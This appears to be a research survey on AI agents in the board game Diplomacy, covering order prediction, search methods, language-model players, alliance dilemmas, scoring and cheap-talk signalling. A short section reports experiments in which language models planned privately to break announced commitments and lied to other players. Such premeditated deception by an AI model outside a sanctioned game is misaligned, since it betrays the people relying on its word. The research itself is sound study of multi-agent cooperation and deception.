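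Mistakes also carry over from one order to the next. DipNet's accuracy fell to 47.5 percent when it had to build on its own earlier orders instead of the correct ones. Under the same conditions, its accuracy on support orders was about 8 percentage points lower for the sixteenth unit in the sequence than for the first.

DipNet predicted the complete set of orders correctly 23.5 percent of the time, whether or not it received the correct earlier orders. The result is the same because the two procedures differ only after a mistake, and one mistake makes the whole set wrong. If a player had five units and each prediction were independently right 61.3 percent of the time, the network would get all five right in only about 9 percent of cases.

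That comparison makes DipNet look better than it is, though. An untrained network restricted to legal orders got 4.2 percent of complete sets right. That would be practically impossible if every set contained five orders with many options each, so the test data must include many short or nearly forced sets. A version given the legal orders and the correct earlier orders, but not the board, predicted 47.8 percent of individual orders and 14.7 percent of complete sets, so human habits and the limits on legal orders account for much of DipNet's score.

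Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a network plays, because it counts an order as wrong even if it has the same effect as the human's or is better. Anthony and colleagues improved the network's design and raised its accuracy on complete no-press turns from 26.9 to 31.4 percent. Yet the most accurate version scored 13.3 percent against six DipNets, while their copy of the original design scored 16.0. The new network sometimes ordered all its units to hold for many turns in a row. The researchers think it learned this from players who abandoned their games, since the records show an absent player's units as holding.

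Most orders are also rare. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, count more than 13,000 orders on the map, many of which hardly ever occur in human games. They therefore described each order to their network by its type and the places involved, so that what the network learns about one support for a move to Burgundy can help it with another. This raised accuracy from 61.3 to 62.0 percent in their version of the task.

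### Sampled Best Response

A network that imitates people proposes plausible actions, but it does not check whether they work. Anthony and colleagues' method of testing candidates against sampled replies, which they call Sampled Best Response, adds this check. It looks only one turn ahead, whereas an exact best response would take in the rest of the game. It uses two policies and a value network, v, which estimates how well a player will eventually do from a given position. For player i in position s, the steps are:

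1. Draw B sets of orders for the other six players from a "base policy", a model of how they play. Call these b₁ to b_B.
2. Draw C candidate actions for player i from a "candidate policy".
3. Combine each candidate c with each bₖ, and use the rules to work out the next position, T(s, (c, bₖ)).
4. Use the value network to estimate player i's prospects in each of those positions, and average them: Q(c) = (1/B) × [v(T(s, (c, b₁))) + … + v(T(s, (c, b_B)))].
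5. Return the candidate with the highest average.

In training, Anthony and colleagues used B = 2 and C = 16, so the program examined only 32 resulting positions for each player.

The fight for Burgundy shows how this works. Suppose the base policy gives two samples. In both, Germany moves from Munich to Burgundy, but Italy attacks Marseille in only one of them. With three French candidates and some invented values, the calculation is:

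| French candidate | Italy attacks Marseille | Italy holds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris to Burgundy, Marseille supports | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| Marseille to Burgundy, Paris supports | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| Both armies hold | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.110 |

The program chooses the first candidate. If Italy attacks, that plan leads to a bounce, while the second gains Burgundy but loses Marseille. If Italy had held in both samples, the first two candidates would have tied, and the program would have had no basis for choosing the safer one. With only two samples, the choice depends partly on which replies come up. The program therefore does not always choose the same action, which is an advantage in a game where predictable players do badly.

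Anthony and colleagues compared exact and sampled best responses in Colonel Blotto, a much smaller game in which players secretly divide coins among several fields and try to outbid each other on each one. With ten coins and six fields, a player has 3,003 possible actions. They ran a standard method for approximating an equilibrium with each kind of response. The sampled version reached in one second an accuracy that took the exact version more than three hours, but it later stopped improving, and the exact version overtakes it given enough time. In Diplomacy, the exact version could not finish even one round of the method.

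The procedure works only as well as its value network. Anthony and colleagues applied a computationally heavy version, with 256 candidates, to their imitation network. One copy with search scored only 15.8 percent against six copies without it, barely more than the 14.3 percent expected of equal players. In the reverse match, one copy without search scored 28.1 percent against six copies with it. They suspect that the value network, trained on human games, misjudged positions that arise when programs play one another. When they applied the same search to networks trained further with Sampled Best Response, it scored 35 to 38 percent against six copies of the same type of network without search. The number of legal actions was the same in both tests, so poor judgement of positions was a larger obstacle than the number of moves.

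Gray and colleagues' results also suggest that a short list of candidate actions is often enough. Their program, SearchBot, usually considered the five most likely actions per unit. That meant 25 actions for a player with five units and about 12 million legal actions. It played out a few turns from the resulting positions before estimating their value. SearchBot scored 51.1 percent against six DipNets, while its own imitation network scored 20.2 percent without search. With only two candidate actions, SearchBot still did far better than the network alone.

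These scores use sum-of-squares scoring, which divides the points of a drawn game in proportion to the square of each player's supply centre count. Players with 16, 12 and 6 centres get about 59, 33 and 8 percent of the points.

### A language model that writes the orders

In DipLLM, Xu and colleagues used a large language model instead of a network built for the Diplomacy map. The program gives the model a text description of the board and prompts it for one unit's order. It adds each order to the description before prompting for the next, then submits the complete set to the game once every unit has an order.

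To train the model, Xu and colleagues had DipNet play games and used a search procedure to estimate the value of different actions. The goal was a policy that favours valuable actions without moving too far from human play:

π(a) is proportional to τ(a)^β × e^Q(a)

Here τ(a) is the probability that DipNet, used as a model of a human player, assigns to action a, and Q(a) is the action's estimated value. A larger β keeps the policy closer to DipNet's.

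This formula applies to complete actions, but the language model chooses one order at a time. Xu and colleagues therefore gave each order a weight equal to the sum of the weights of all the complete actions it could still lead to. They proved that choosing orders in proportion to these weights gives each complete action the same probability as the original formula. Computing the weights exactly would require summing over an enormous number of actions, so they estimated the weights from a sample. Although the method is exact in theory, the training data therefore still depend on which actions the search sampled.

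In tests against a mixed group of programs, DipLLM scored 23.0 percent and Cicero 20.8 percent. Cicero, a 2022 program from Meta, can also negotiate in English, but these were no-press games, and all the programs played without search, which is normally an important part of Cicero's play. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues put one DipLLM against six copies of Cicero using search, and it still won more than one seventh of the games. DipLLM needed only 10 to 20 percent of Cicero's time per turn.

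Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM used 1.5 percent of the data that Cicero required. This figure is uncertain because they estimated Cicero's data from the computing hardware it used. It also leaves out the language model's pretraining text and the human games used to train DipNet, which generated DipLLM's training examples. In a fairer comparison, they trained both DipLLM and DipNet further on the same new games. DipNet was better at first, but DipLLM overtook it after 100 games and led by 6.7 percentage points after 500.

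They also tested how much it helped to choose orders one unit at a time, by playing four versions of the language model against six DipNets:

| How the model gives orders | Without Diplomacy training | With Diplomacy training |
|---|---|---|
| All units in one answer | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| One unit at a time | 9.9% | 29.4% |

Training tripled the score of the model that handled units separately but barely changed the score of the one that gave all its orders in one answer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of choices at each step, which is probably only part of the explanation. Language models write text sequentially, so even a model that gives all its orders in one answer can take the earlier orders into account as it writes each new one. The separate version also gets a new question about each unit, and its training includes a value for each order. Either difference could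 help the model match orders to units, even if there were far fewer legal actions.

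## Is Diplomacy a social dilemma? Shared gains inside a zero-sum game

A program playing Diplomacy has to decide which players to help, even if it can search through millions of legal orders. Supporting another player's unit keeps one of its own in place, and the other player may take the whole gain. AI researchers often describe this as a social dilemma, in which players would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Diplomacy fits the description only partly, because its players compete for a fixed total.

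### The four payoffs

In the simplest case, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

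1. R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation is better than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R or P > S: there is a reason to defect.

If T > R, a player may defect out of greed. If P > S, a player may defect out of fear that the other will. The three classic examples differ in which of these motives they contain:

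| Game | R | P | S | T | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Both |

No single order in Diplomacy is cooperation or defection, since an alliance consists of many orders over many turns. Leibo and colleagues extended the definition of a social dilemma to such games. A researcher classes one set of policies as cooperative and another as defecting, and has them play each other from some position. R is the long-run payoff when both players use a cooperative policy, and the other three payoffs come from the other pairings. If the four conditions hold from at least one position, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

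Leibo and colleagues tried this on two small video games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each can temporarily remove the other by hitting it twice with a beam. The agents learned to shoot more when apples were scarce or when removal lasted longer. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Gathering's payoffs mostly formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, while Wolfpack's formed all three classic games, depending on the settings.

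Giving the agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming the beam is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so in each game the larger network could learn the harder skill. Skill and incentives are similarly hard to tell apart in Diplomacy. A program that never supports its neighbours may have found that helping them doesn't improve its own results, or it may not have learned to match its support orders to their moves.

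### A fixed total can still leave room for allies

Diplomacy is not a social dilemma for its seven players as a group. Under the usual scoring systems, the points add up to the same total however the game ends, so the players can never all gain together. Every outcome is therefore Pareto-efficient, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse.

Two of the seven can still gain together at the expense of the rest. Suppose A and B are allies against C, and each can either keep to the alliance or betray the other. The payoffs to A, B and C in one turn are:

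| | B cooperates | B betrays A |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2, −4 | −2, 3, −1 |
| A betrays B | 3, −2, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each set of payoffs adds up to zero. For A and B, R = 2, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 3. The first three conditions hold because 2 > 0, 2 > −2 and 4 > 1. The fourth holds in both forms because 3 > 2 and 0 > −2. A and B are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and C loses what they gain by cooperating.

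These numbers are adapted from Rosen's model in *Diplomacy and Game Theory*, published on The Diplomatic Pouch, but the betrayed player loses more here. In the model, each of three players can hold, attack both rivals, or attack one while supporting the other. An attack is worth 1, plus 2 if another player supports it and minus 1 if the victim is also attacking the attacker. Attacking both rivals is always the best choice for a single turn, but if everyone does it, everyone gets 0. Two players who support each other against the third get 2 each. Rosen gives the betrayed ally a payoff of 0, but his scoring rule produces −1. With a payoff of 0, greed would be the only reason to break the alliance, but −1 adds fear of betrayal.

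Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) call this an alliance dilemma in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. They define it as a social dilemma that arises between two players of a zero-sum game when the other players follow given strategies. Only what they call a strict alliance dilemma must also meet the third condition, 2R > T + S.

To see how common such dilemmas are, they generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions each. In each game, they fixed one player's strategy and checked the payoffs of the other two, trying 11 strategies that ranged from always choosing one action to always choosing the other. An alliance dilemma appeared in 54 percent of the games, and 12 percent of those were strict. These tiny games can't show how often the problem arises in Diplomacy, but they show that it can arise even when the total payoff is fixed.

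However, having more than two players is not enough to create an alliance dilemma. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents, includes an eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors in which players score only in one-on-one conflicts. Alliances are possible in principle, but two players seem to have no way to help each other, whereas Diplomacy players can do so with support orders.

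A pair can also find a worthwhile deal without knowing much about the other players. *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) studies two players who fight a common adversary in separate contests, where one can transfer part of its budget to the other. Suppose they know the adversary's budget, or each other's, only to within some factor. However large that factor is, some games have a transfer that benefits both players in every case they consider possible. This result is about whether a good deal exists, but a Diplomacy player also has to worry about whether an ally will keep it.

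### Why learning agents fail to form alliances

Hughes and colleagues next tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning finds these joint gains. In their game Matching, three players each choose one of two actions. If all choose the same action, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. When one stubborn player always chose the first action, the two learning agents could get 1/2 each by both choosing the second, but an agent that did so alone got nothing. Unless they started with the best solution, they ended up copying the stubborn player and got 1/3 each. Fear was the only obstacle to cooperation, since T and R are both 1/2.

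In Odd One Out, a player whose choice differs from the other two takes everything. Against the same stubborn opponent, two allies would do best if each matched it three times in four, for an average of 3/8 each. But both agents learned never to match it, so the stubborn player was the odd one out every time and the agents got nothing.

A third game, Gifting, is closer to trading favours. Three players start with five chips each and take turns giving one of their own chips to another player or throwing it away. Whoever finishes with the most chips wins a payoff of 1, which tied players share. If everyone throws their chips away, the game is a three-way draw worth 1/3 each. Two players who exchanged chips would get 1/2 each, but either could accept a gift and give nothing back. Three learning agents quickly stopped giving. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one agent with a program that copied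 one learner's actions, that learner began giving, and the pair got a two-way draw. The agents could learn to exchange chips if another player reliably returned the favour, but they could not establish that pattern themselves.

Contracts solved the problem. In one version, two agents who proposed the same exchange had to carry it out. A pair that could sign such contracts reliably shared the win and shut out a third agent that could not. In another version, agents could break a contract but received a penalty of 1 if they did not fulfil it within six steps. At first, agents learned never to sign, because early in training they acted almost at random and kept incurring penalties. Hughes and colleagues had to force them to offer contracts at least some of the time before they learned that keeping one benefited them.

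Diplomacy's rules provide no such contracts, and the experiments don't show what could replace them. Hughes and colleagues did not test Diplomacy, and they left alliance dilemmas that unfold over many steps to future work. It is plausible that Diplomacy is a sequential social dilemma for some pairs of players, but nobody in this line of work has measured the four payoffs on its board.

### When retaliation can hold an alliance together

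Diplomacy players meet again every turn, so they can punish betrayal. Suppose A and B face the same payoffs each turn and plan to cooperate until one of them betrays the other, then to fight for the rest of the game. Let the discount factor δ be how much one point next turn is worth now. It can also stand for the probability that the situation will last another turn.

If A stays loyal, its total payoff is 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − δ). If A betrays B now, it gets 3 this turn and 0 from then on. Loyalty is at least as good if:

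2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

The threat is believable because once the fighting starts, a player who cooperates alone gets −2 instead of 0. But permanent fighting from the first turn is also an equilibrium, so a δ above 1/3 makes an alliance possible but doesn't guarantee one.

For other payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This doesn't depend on the sucker's payoff, so Rosen's numbers give the same threshold of 1/3.

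This threshold is very low. A situation with a one-in-three chance of lasting another turn lasts only one and a half turns on average. An average of 20 turns, the length of a typical human no-press game, corresponds to δ = 0.95. On these numbers alone, alliances should rarely break. Players do betray each other, so the model must leave out something that explains why.

This account omits that the victim runs out of supply centres. Suppose the payoffs are centres and C has 12 left. The alliance takes four a turn, so it can last only three turns. On the third, A and B have no future joint gains to protect, and betrayal gains a player three centres instead of two. If both expect betrayal on the third turn, they have no future joint gains to protect on the second either, and the same reasoning applies to the first. Uncertainty about when the end will come can prevent cooperation from collapsing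 this way, but a published time limit brings the problem back.

Alliances are harder to sustain because only one player can win. As an alliance succeeds, both partners get closer to the 18 centres needed for victory. If they divide the whole board equally, each has 17 and can win by taking one more. A betrayal that brings a player to 18 ends the game, so the other has no turn in which to retaliate.

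The alliance also depends on B being able to retaliate. If A's attack weakens B so much that A still gains 1 a turn afterwards, P rises from 0 to 1 and the threshold rises to 1/2. C can raise it further by offering A an alliance against B on the same terms, worth 2 a turn to each. A would then get 3 now and 2 a turn later, which is better than staying with B for any value of δ. C has a strong reason to make this offer because it is losing 4 a turn. B can respond with a counteroffer, so no pair is secure.

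Other players can also make an alliance safer. Rosen considers Austria and Italy natural partners at the start, because an Austria that attacked Italy would almost certainly fall to Russia and Turkey. Italy could make quick gains against Austria but would soon have to defend them against Russia and Turkey. This threat reduces T for both partners.

A player close to winning can remove the other players' temptation to defect. Calhamer, in *Objectives Other Than Winning*, describes a postal game in which three players had 17, 11 and 6 centres. If the smallest attacked the second, the leader would win at once. The two joined forces and got a three-way draw. If a draw is worth 1/3 and the leader's win is worth nothing to the others, then R = 1/3 and the other three payoffs are 0. The two smaller players have no reason to defect out of greed or fear, so this is no longer a social dilemma. They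 still have to coordinate their orders, which Calhamer thought was difficult for players who had been fighting each other and had left their units in the wrong places.

### How scoring changes the temptation

Calhamer's two defenders cooperated partly because of how they valued the result. The second player could have given the leader a centre and finished second with 10 centres, but cared only about wins and draws.

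Suppose A, B and C have 14, 12 and 8 centres and are about to agree to a draw. A could first take one centre from B, which would leave them with 15, 11 and 8. Or A could gamble on a larger betrayal that leads either to a solo win or to elimination. The incentives depend on the scoring:

| Scoring | A's share of the draw | Gain from one more centre | Chance of winning needed to gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
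| Solo wins only | 0% | 0 | Any |
| Equal draw | 33.3% | 0 | Above 33.3% |
| Centre count | 41.2% | 2.9 points | Above 41.2% |
| Sum of squares | 48.5% | 6.4 points | Above 48.5% |

If only solos count, A should accept any gamble, even at poor odds. Under centre-count and sum-of-squares scoring, A has more to lose by gambling but can gain by stealing a centre just before the draw. If the draw is shared equally, A has no reason to do this unless it eliminates someone. A failed betrayal usually leaves the attacker with something, so the real thresholds would be lower.

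Some players value only solos. In *Whittling the Draw Size and the Win Only School*, Birsan recalls that the principle in New York in the 1960s was "Either I win or there is another result," and the size of a draw did not matter. Such preferences also make the game non-zero-sum, because a draw gives everyone nothing while a solo gives one player everything. They leave a player who can't win with no reason to stop the leader. Calhamer describes a milder version of the school, whose members treated a draw as second best.

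He defended equal draws because they give the smallest power a reason to keep fighting. If that power collapsed, the leader might win. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player with one centre in a 17–16–1 draw gets about 0.2 percent of the points instead of a third. In *Moderate scoring systems*, a discussion on the website webDiplomacy, a player trying sum-of-squares for the first time complained that powers with one or two centres had almost no incentive to survive, while strong powers fought over centres that did nothing to secure a draw or a win.

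Equal draws create a different problem. Calhamer worried that if draws were worth too much, a few players might eliminate the others and share the result without trying to win. But players would have less reason to unite against a leader if draws were worth too little. In the webDiplomacy discussion, JECE (2022) similarly complained that winner-takes-all scoring gave players so much to lose that they settled for a draw too early.

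Credit for second place mostly helps the leader. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* points out that the leader can promise second place to the most dangerous opponent and keep the promise without giving anything up. Time limits also distort play, because they encourage players to grab centres in the last year. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* gives an eyewitness account of a player colluding with another to take five or six centres on the final move.

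This matters for AI research because a program learns to pursue whatever its score rewards. A program that optimises a sum-of-squares score, which Gray and colleagues mostly used, has a reason to take an ally's supply centre even when that brings it no closer to a solo win.

### Welfare Diplomacy: a version in which everyone can gain

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, wanted to measure cooperation among all seven players, which no division of a fixed total allows. They also objected that standard Diplomacy encourages skill at deception and at combining against others. They changed three rules:

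1. After each Winter, players receive Welfare Points equal to their supply centres minus their units.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years.
3. Each player tries to collect as many Welfare Points as possible, and there is no winner.

A power with five centres and five units earns nothing that year, while one with five centres and two units earns three points. Everyone can gain by disarming, but a power that disarms alone may lose its centres to a neighbour. Mukobi and colleagues considered a simpler change, a score based on the square root of each player's centre count. They expected players to take the unoccupied centres and then stand still, which would require less cooperation than disarming together.

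Mukobi and colleagues proved that agreements to disarm can be equilibria on a simplified map with at least six players. Every player takes one neutral centre, all disband their units in an agreed year, and the others punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Disarming earlier is better for everyone. The agreement fails only if the agreed date leaves two years to play, because a cheat can then seize enough undefended centres before the others can retaliate. Mukobi and colleagues expect similar equilibria on the full map but have not proved this.

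Their main measure, Nash welfare, is the product of the seven players' average yearly points, with the seventh root taken to put the result on the scale of one player's points. If all seven average 3 points, Nash welfare is 3. If six average 3.5 and one averages 0, the ordinary average is still 3, but Nash welfare is 0. A second measure, exploitability, estimates how much one or two players could gain by abandoning the group's behaviour.

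The first results are for language models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Each test used seven copies of one model in games lasting ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare. Both GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than players choosing random actions, but many of the other models did not. Welfare was higher when the models had more rounds of messages.

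GPT-4's cooperation was easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that behaved like GPT-4 until the other players had ten or fewer units combined, or until three years had passed, and then switched to a conquest program trained by Anthony and colleagues. It disarmed again to collect points once it had more than ten centres or when two years remained. Even a single exploiter profited. The language models could agree to disarm, but they could not enforce the agreement. They often failed to defend themselves and kept attributing peaceful motives to an attacker long after the attacks began.

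Language models also captured far fewer centres from one another in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game. Mukobi and colleagues take this as evidence that the new rules encourage cooperation, but it is weak evidence of cooperative skill because the rules directly reward having fewer units, and a passive player would capture few centres too. The researchers ran only five games per condition, mostly among copies of the same model, and Welfare Diplomacy has no community of expert human players to compare the models with.

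Tang, Zhou and colleagues later included Diplomacy in *DSGBench* (2025), a set of six games that tests language models on planning, social reasoning and teamwork. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae used it to study translation errors in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026). Seven copies of the language model Gemma 4 played four-year games. In some games, three powers wrote in another language and a translation program passed messages between the groups. Nash welfare was higher when the players could exchange meaningful messages than when they had none or received random ones. Translation had little effect on welfare but more on failed orders and clashes between units. Failed orders and clashes also tended to be more common in games where a translator more often turned "disarmament" into "armament", although the correlations were modest.

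## Trust, signals and betrayal when no promise binds

An alliance can benefit both partners, but one of them often has to act before knowing whether the other will keep its word. Suppose it is Fall and France has an army in Burgundy. The army can take Belgium, which is empty and out of everyone else's reach, or it can attack a German army holding Munich. The attack would fail without support because it would be one against one, but Italy has an army in Tyrolia and promises to support it.

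Suppose taking Belgium is worth 1 to France and taking Munich is worth 2, because Germany would also lose a centre. If p is the probability that Italy keeps its promise, attacking Munich is worth 2p on average. France should attack Munich if 2p > 1, so p must be above one half.

France trusts Italy if it attacks because of the promise. Trust here means taking an action that benefits a player only if another player keeps a promise that nobody enforces. France could be fairly sure of Italy's honesty and still take Belgium instead, but that would be a prediction rather than trust, because France would risk nothing on Italy's word. France could also attack without any promise, because Italy clearly wants Germany weakened and has attacked Munich before. It would then be relying on its judgment of Italy's interests, as it might with an enemy.

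Reciprocity means returning a favour or an injury. If France helped Italy into Trieste last year, Italy may support France's attack in return. That history makes Italy's promise easier to believe, but France still bears the risk that Italy will break it. Only commitment removes that risk, because France would not need to trust Italy if Italy could submit an order that it was unable to change.

Some software for Diplomacy programs makes agreements binding. In BANDANA, a framework for negotiating agents, a program can propose that a particular unit carry out a particular order in a particular season. Once the other side accepts, neither can go back on the deal. *Agent Madoff* (2019) notes that this rule greatly affects an agent's strategy. A program can therefore negotiate well in BANDANA without judging whether its partner is honest.

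### Lies, broken promises and betrayals

If the Italian support never comes, France will want to know why. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. A broken promise is a mismatch between what a player promised and what the player did. A betrayal is a deliberate act against a partner who is relying on the betrayer. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others:

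| What Italy does | Lie | Broken promise | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises support while planning to attack France, then attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Means to help, then accepts a better offer from Germany | No | Yes | Yes |
| Promises support without meaning it, then changes its mind and helps | Yes | No | No |
| Means to help, but writes the order wrongly | No | Yes | No |
| Attacks a long-standing ally to whom it has promised nothing | No | No | Yes |

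The published orders show that a player broke a promise, but whether the player lied depends on what they intended when they made it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in experiments with language models. Each model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, then chose its actual move. If the plan already differed from the announcement, the researchers counted the broken commitment as premeditated. In some games, more than 90 percent of broken commitments were premeditated, but for one model in one game the figure was 4.5 percent. The private plan is also text the model generated, so it is imperfect evidence of what caused the move.

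One of their results also shows why a broken promise need not be a betrayal. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, five copies of Llama 4 Maverick usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke their commitments 98 percent of the time, which left everyone better off.

Research on Diplomacy does not always distinguish these terms. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, counts a commitment as honest only if the player means it when making it and later upholds it, so a sincere promise becomes dishonest if the player changes their mind. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tracks promises made by language models, uses "betrayal rate" for the share of promises broken, including those broken by failing to act.

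### When cheap talk is informative

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue against two assumptions that economists have sometimes made. The first is that a promise conveys no information when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, which would mean that France learns nothing from one. The second is that people who can talk will generally reach an efficient outcome.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. A sender knows something the receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects both. Suppose Austria knows how serious a coming Turkish attack is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Russia considers every value equally likely. Russia wants to send an amount of help equal to the threat, while Austria wants 0.1 more than that. Each is less satisfied the further the help is from its ideal.

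Austria cannot credibly report the exact figure, because if Russia believed it, Austria would always add 0.1. But it can credibly send one of two vaguer messages, "minor" for threats below 0.3 and "serious" for threats above. Russia responds with the middle of the range, sending 0.15 after "minor" and 0.65 after "serious". If the threat is 0.2, Austria wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does best by truthfully saying "minor". If the threat is exactly 0.3, Austria wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it does equally well with either message.

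More generally, if Austria wants b more than Russia does, the dividing line x must satisfy:

x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

If b is 0.25 or more, no dividing line is left between 0 and 1, and Austria's messages tell Russia nothing. If b is only 0.05, Austria can credibly distinguish three levels of threat. Crawford and Sobel proved that communication takes this form in every equilibrium of their model: the sender reveals only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel also found that messages become more informative as the two players' preferences become more similar. (Kono and Kandori later corrected the proof of the first result, in a 2021 corrigendum, but confirmed the result itself.)

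Even when informative talk is possible, it may not happen. If Russia ignores every message, Austria has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if Austria's words mean nothing, Russia is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. However, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that human senders usually reveal more than the theory predicts.

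Promises in Diplomacy are mostly about what a player will do, not about facts the player already knows. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) studies this kind of talk. Suppose two allies each have an army next to the same empty centre. If only one enters, that player gains 2 and the other gains 1, because an enemy can no longer take the centre. If both enter, they bounce, and if neither does, the centre stays empty, so both get 0 in either case.

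Without messages, and with neither ally having a natural claim to the centre, the equilibrium is for each to enter two times out of three. Exactly one of them enters in 4/9 of cases, or 44 percent. Now let both announce a plan at the same time. If the plans are compatible, they carry them out, and otherwise they choose as before, which is worth 2/3 to each on average. If q is the probability of announcing "I will enter", the two announcements are equally good when:

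2(1 − q) + (2/3)q = q + (2/3)(1 − q), which gives q = 4/5.

The announcements are then compatible 32 percent of the time. The allies also succeed in 4/9 of the remaining cases, so their overall success rate rises to 62 percent. Farrell shows more generally that players in games like this one can partly coordinate by talking, but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

The allies do not need to trust each other to carry out compatible plans. Once one has announced that it will enter and the other that it will stay out, neither gains by doing anything else. But if Italy wants the French army busy at Munich in any case, it would make France the same promise whether it meant to help or attack, so in a single turn France would learn nothing from it. The promise becomes believable only if Italy has something to lose later, such as France's cooperation.

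### Orders as messages

In a no-press game, an Italian player who wants peace with Austria can order Venice to support the Austrian fleet in Trieste in Spring 1901. Austria can read the offer even if the fleet moves away. Germany can suggest a French move to Belgium by supporting it before France has ordered it. France can order its armies in Paris and Marseille to bounce in Burgundy, to keep Germany out for a turn and to propose that both powers leave the province empty. Near the end of a game, a player can suggest a draw by declining to build new units.

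Players also signal with orders that can't succeed. In an example from Paquette and colleagues, Russia orders its army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London. Neither army can reach London, so the only purpose of the order is to suggest that France attack England. Another convention is to offer peace or a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter.

How much players can express this way depends on the software. Some sites accept invalid orders and publish them without carrying them out, while others accept only valid ones. Older email adjudicators rejected support for a province the supporting unit could not enter, but accepted almost any convoy order for an army, even from a fleet in port, so players could use a fleet to suggest nearly any attack on land.

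Signalling with orders differs from cheap talk because it usually means giving up another use of the unit. A unit that supports Trieste as a gesture cannot move or defend another province that turn. This can make the gesture more convincing, since a player planning an immediate attack would rather use the unit for that. But every player sees the signal, so two players cannot use it to agree secretly to attack a third.

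Signals are also ambiguous. If England orders a convoy of a German unit to Norway only to suggest an attack on Russia, Germany may expect England to provide the convoy next turn and feel cheated when it doesn't. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the professional player Zijlstra recalls playing Austria in a no-press game against Meta's program Diplodocus, which played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre, which human players often see as an act of war. Such readings are human conventions, and a program trained partly by playing itself may not share them.

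### How often players support one another

Paquette and colleagues tried to measure cooperation from the orders alone. They counted cross-power supports, in which a unit supports another player's unit, and calculated two ratios:

- cross-power support ratio = cross-power supports ÷ all supports
- effective ratio = effective cross-power supports ÷ all cross-power supports

A cross-power support is effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. They compared human games with 1,000 games for each version of DipNet, in which copies of the same version played all seven powers. One version only imitated humans, while another had also trained by self-play. Multiplying the two ratios gives the number of effective cross-power supports per 1,000 support orders, shown in the last column:

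| Players | Cross-power support ratio | Effective ratio | Effective per 1,000 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11.3 |
| Humans, public-press | 11.8% | 12.1% | 14.3 |
| Humans, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34.0 |
| DipNet, imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| DipNet, self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |
| DipNet, imitation without the board | 12.1% | 0.62% | 0.8 |

People who could talk privately supported other powers about as often as people who could not talk at all, but their support was three times as likely to be decisive. Paquette and colleagues take this as evidence that cheap talk promotes cooperation, but it doesn't necessarily show more trust. Messages help players match their supports to each other's orders, which would make support more effective even without more trust. People also chose which variant to play, and those who chose to play with private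 messages may differ in other ways.

The imitation agent's supports for other powers were effective 10.2 percent of the time, against 7.7 percent for humans in no-press games. But it supported other powers half as often, so it gave fewer effective supports overall. The comparison is also uneven because most of its training games were full-press games with the messages removed. Self-play made the agent support others more often but less effectively. The version without the board supported them even more often and almost never to any effect, so the frequency of support alone is a poor measure of cooperation.

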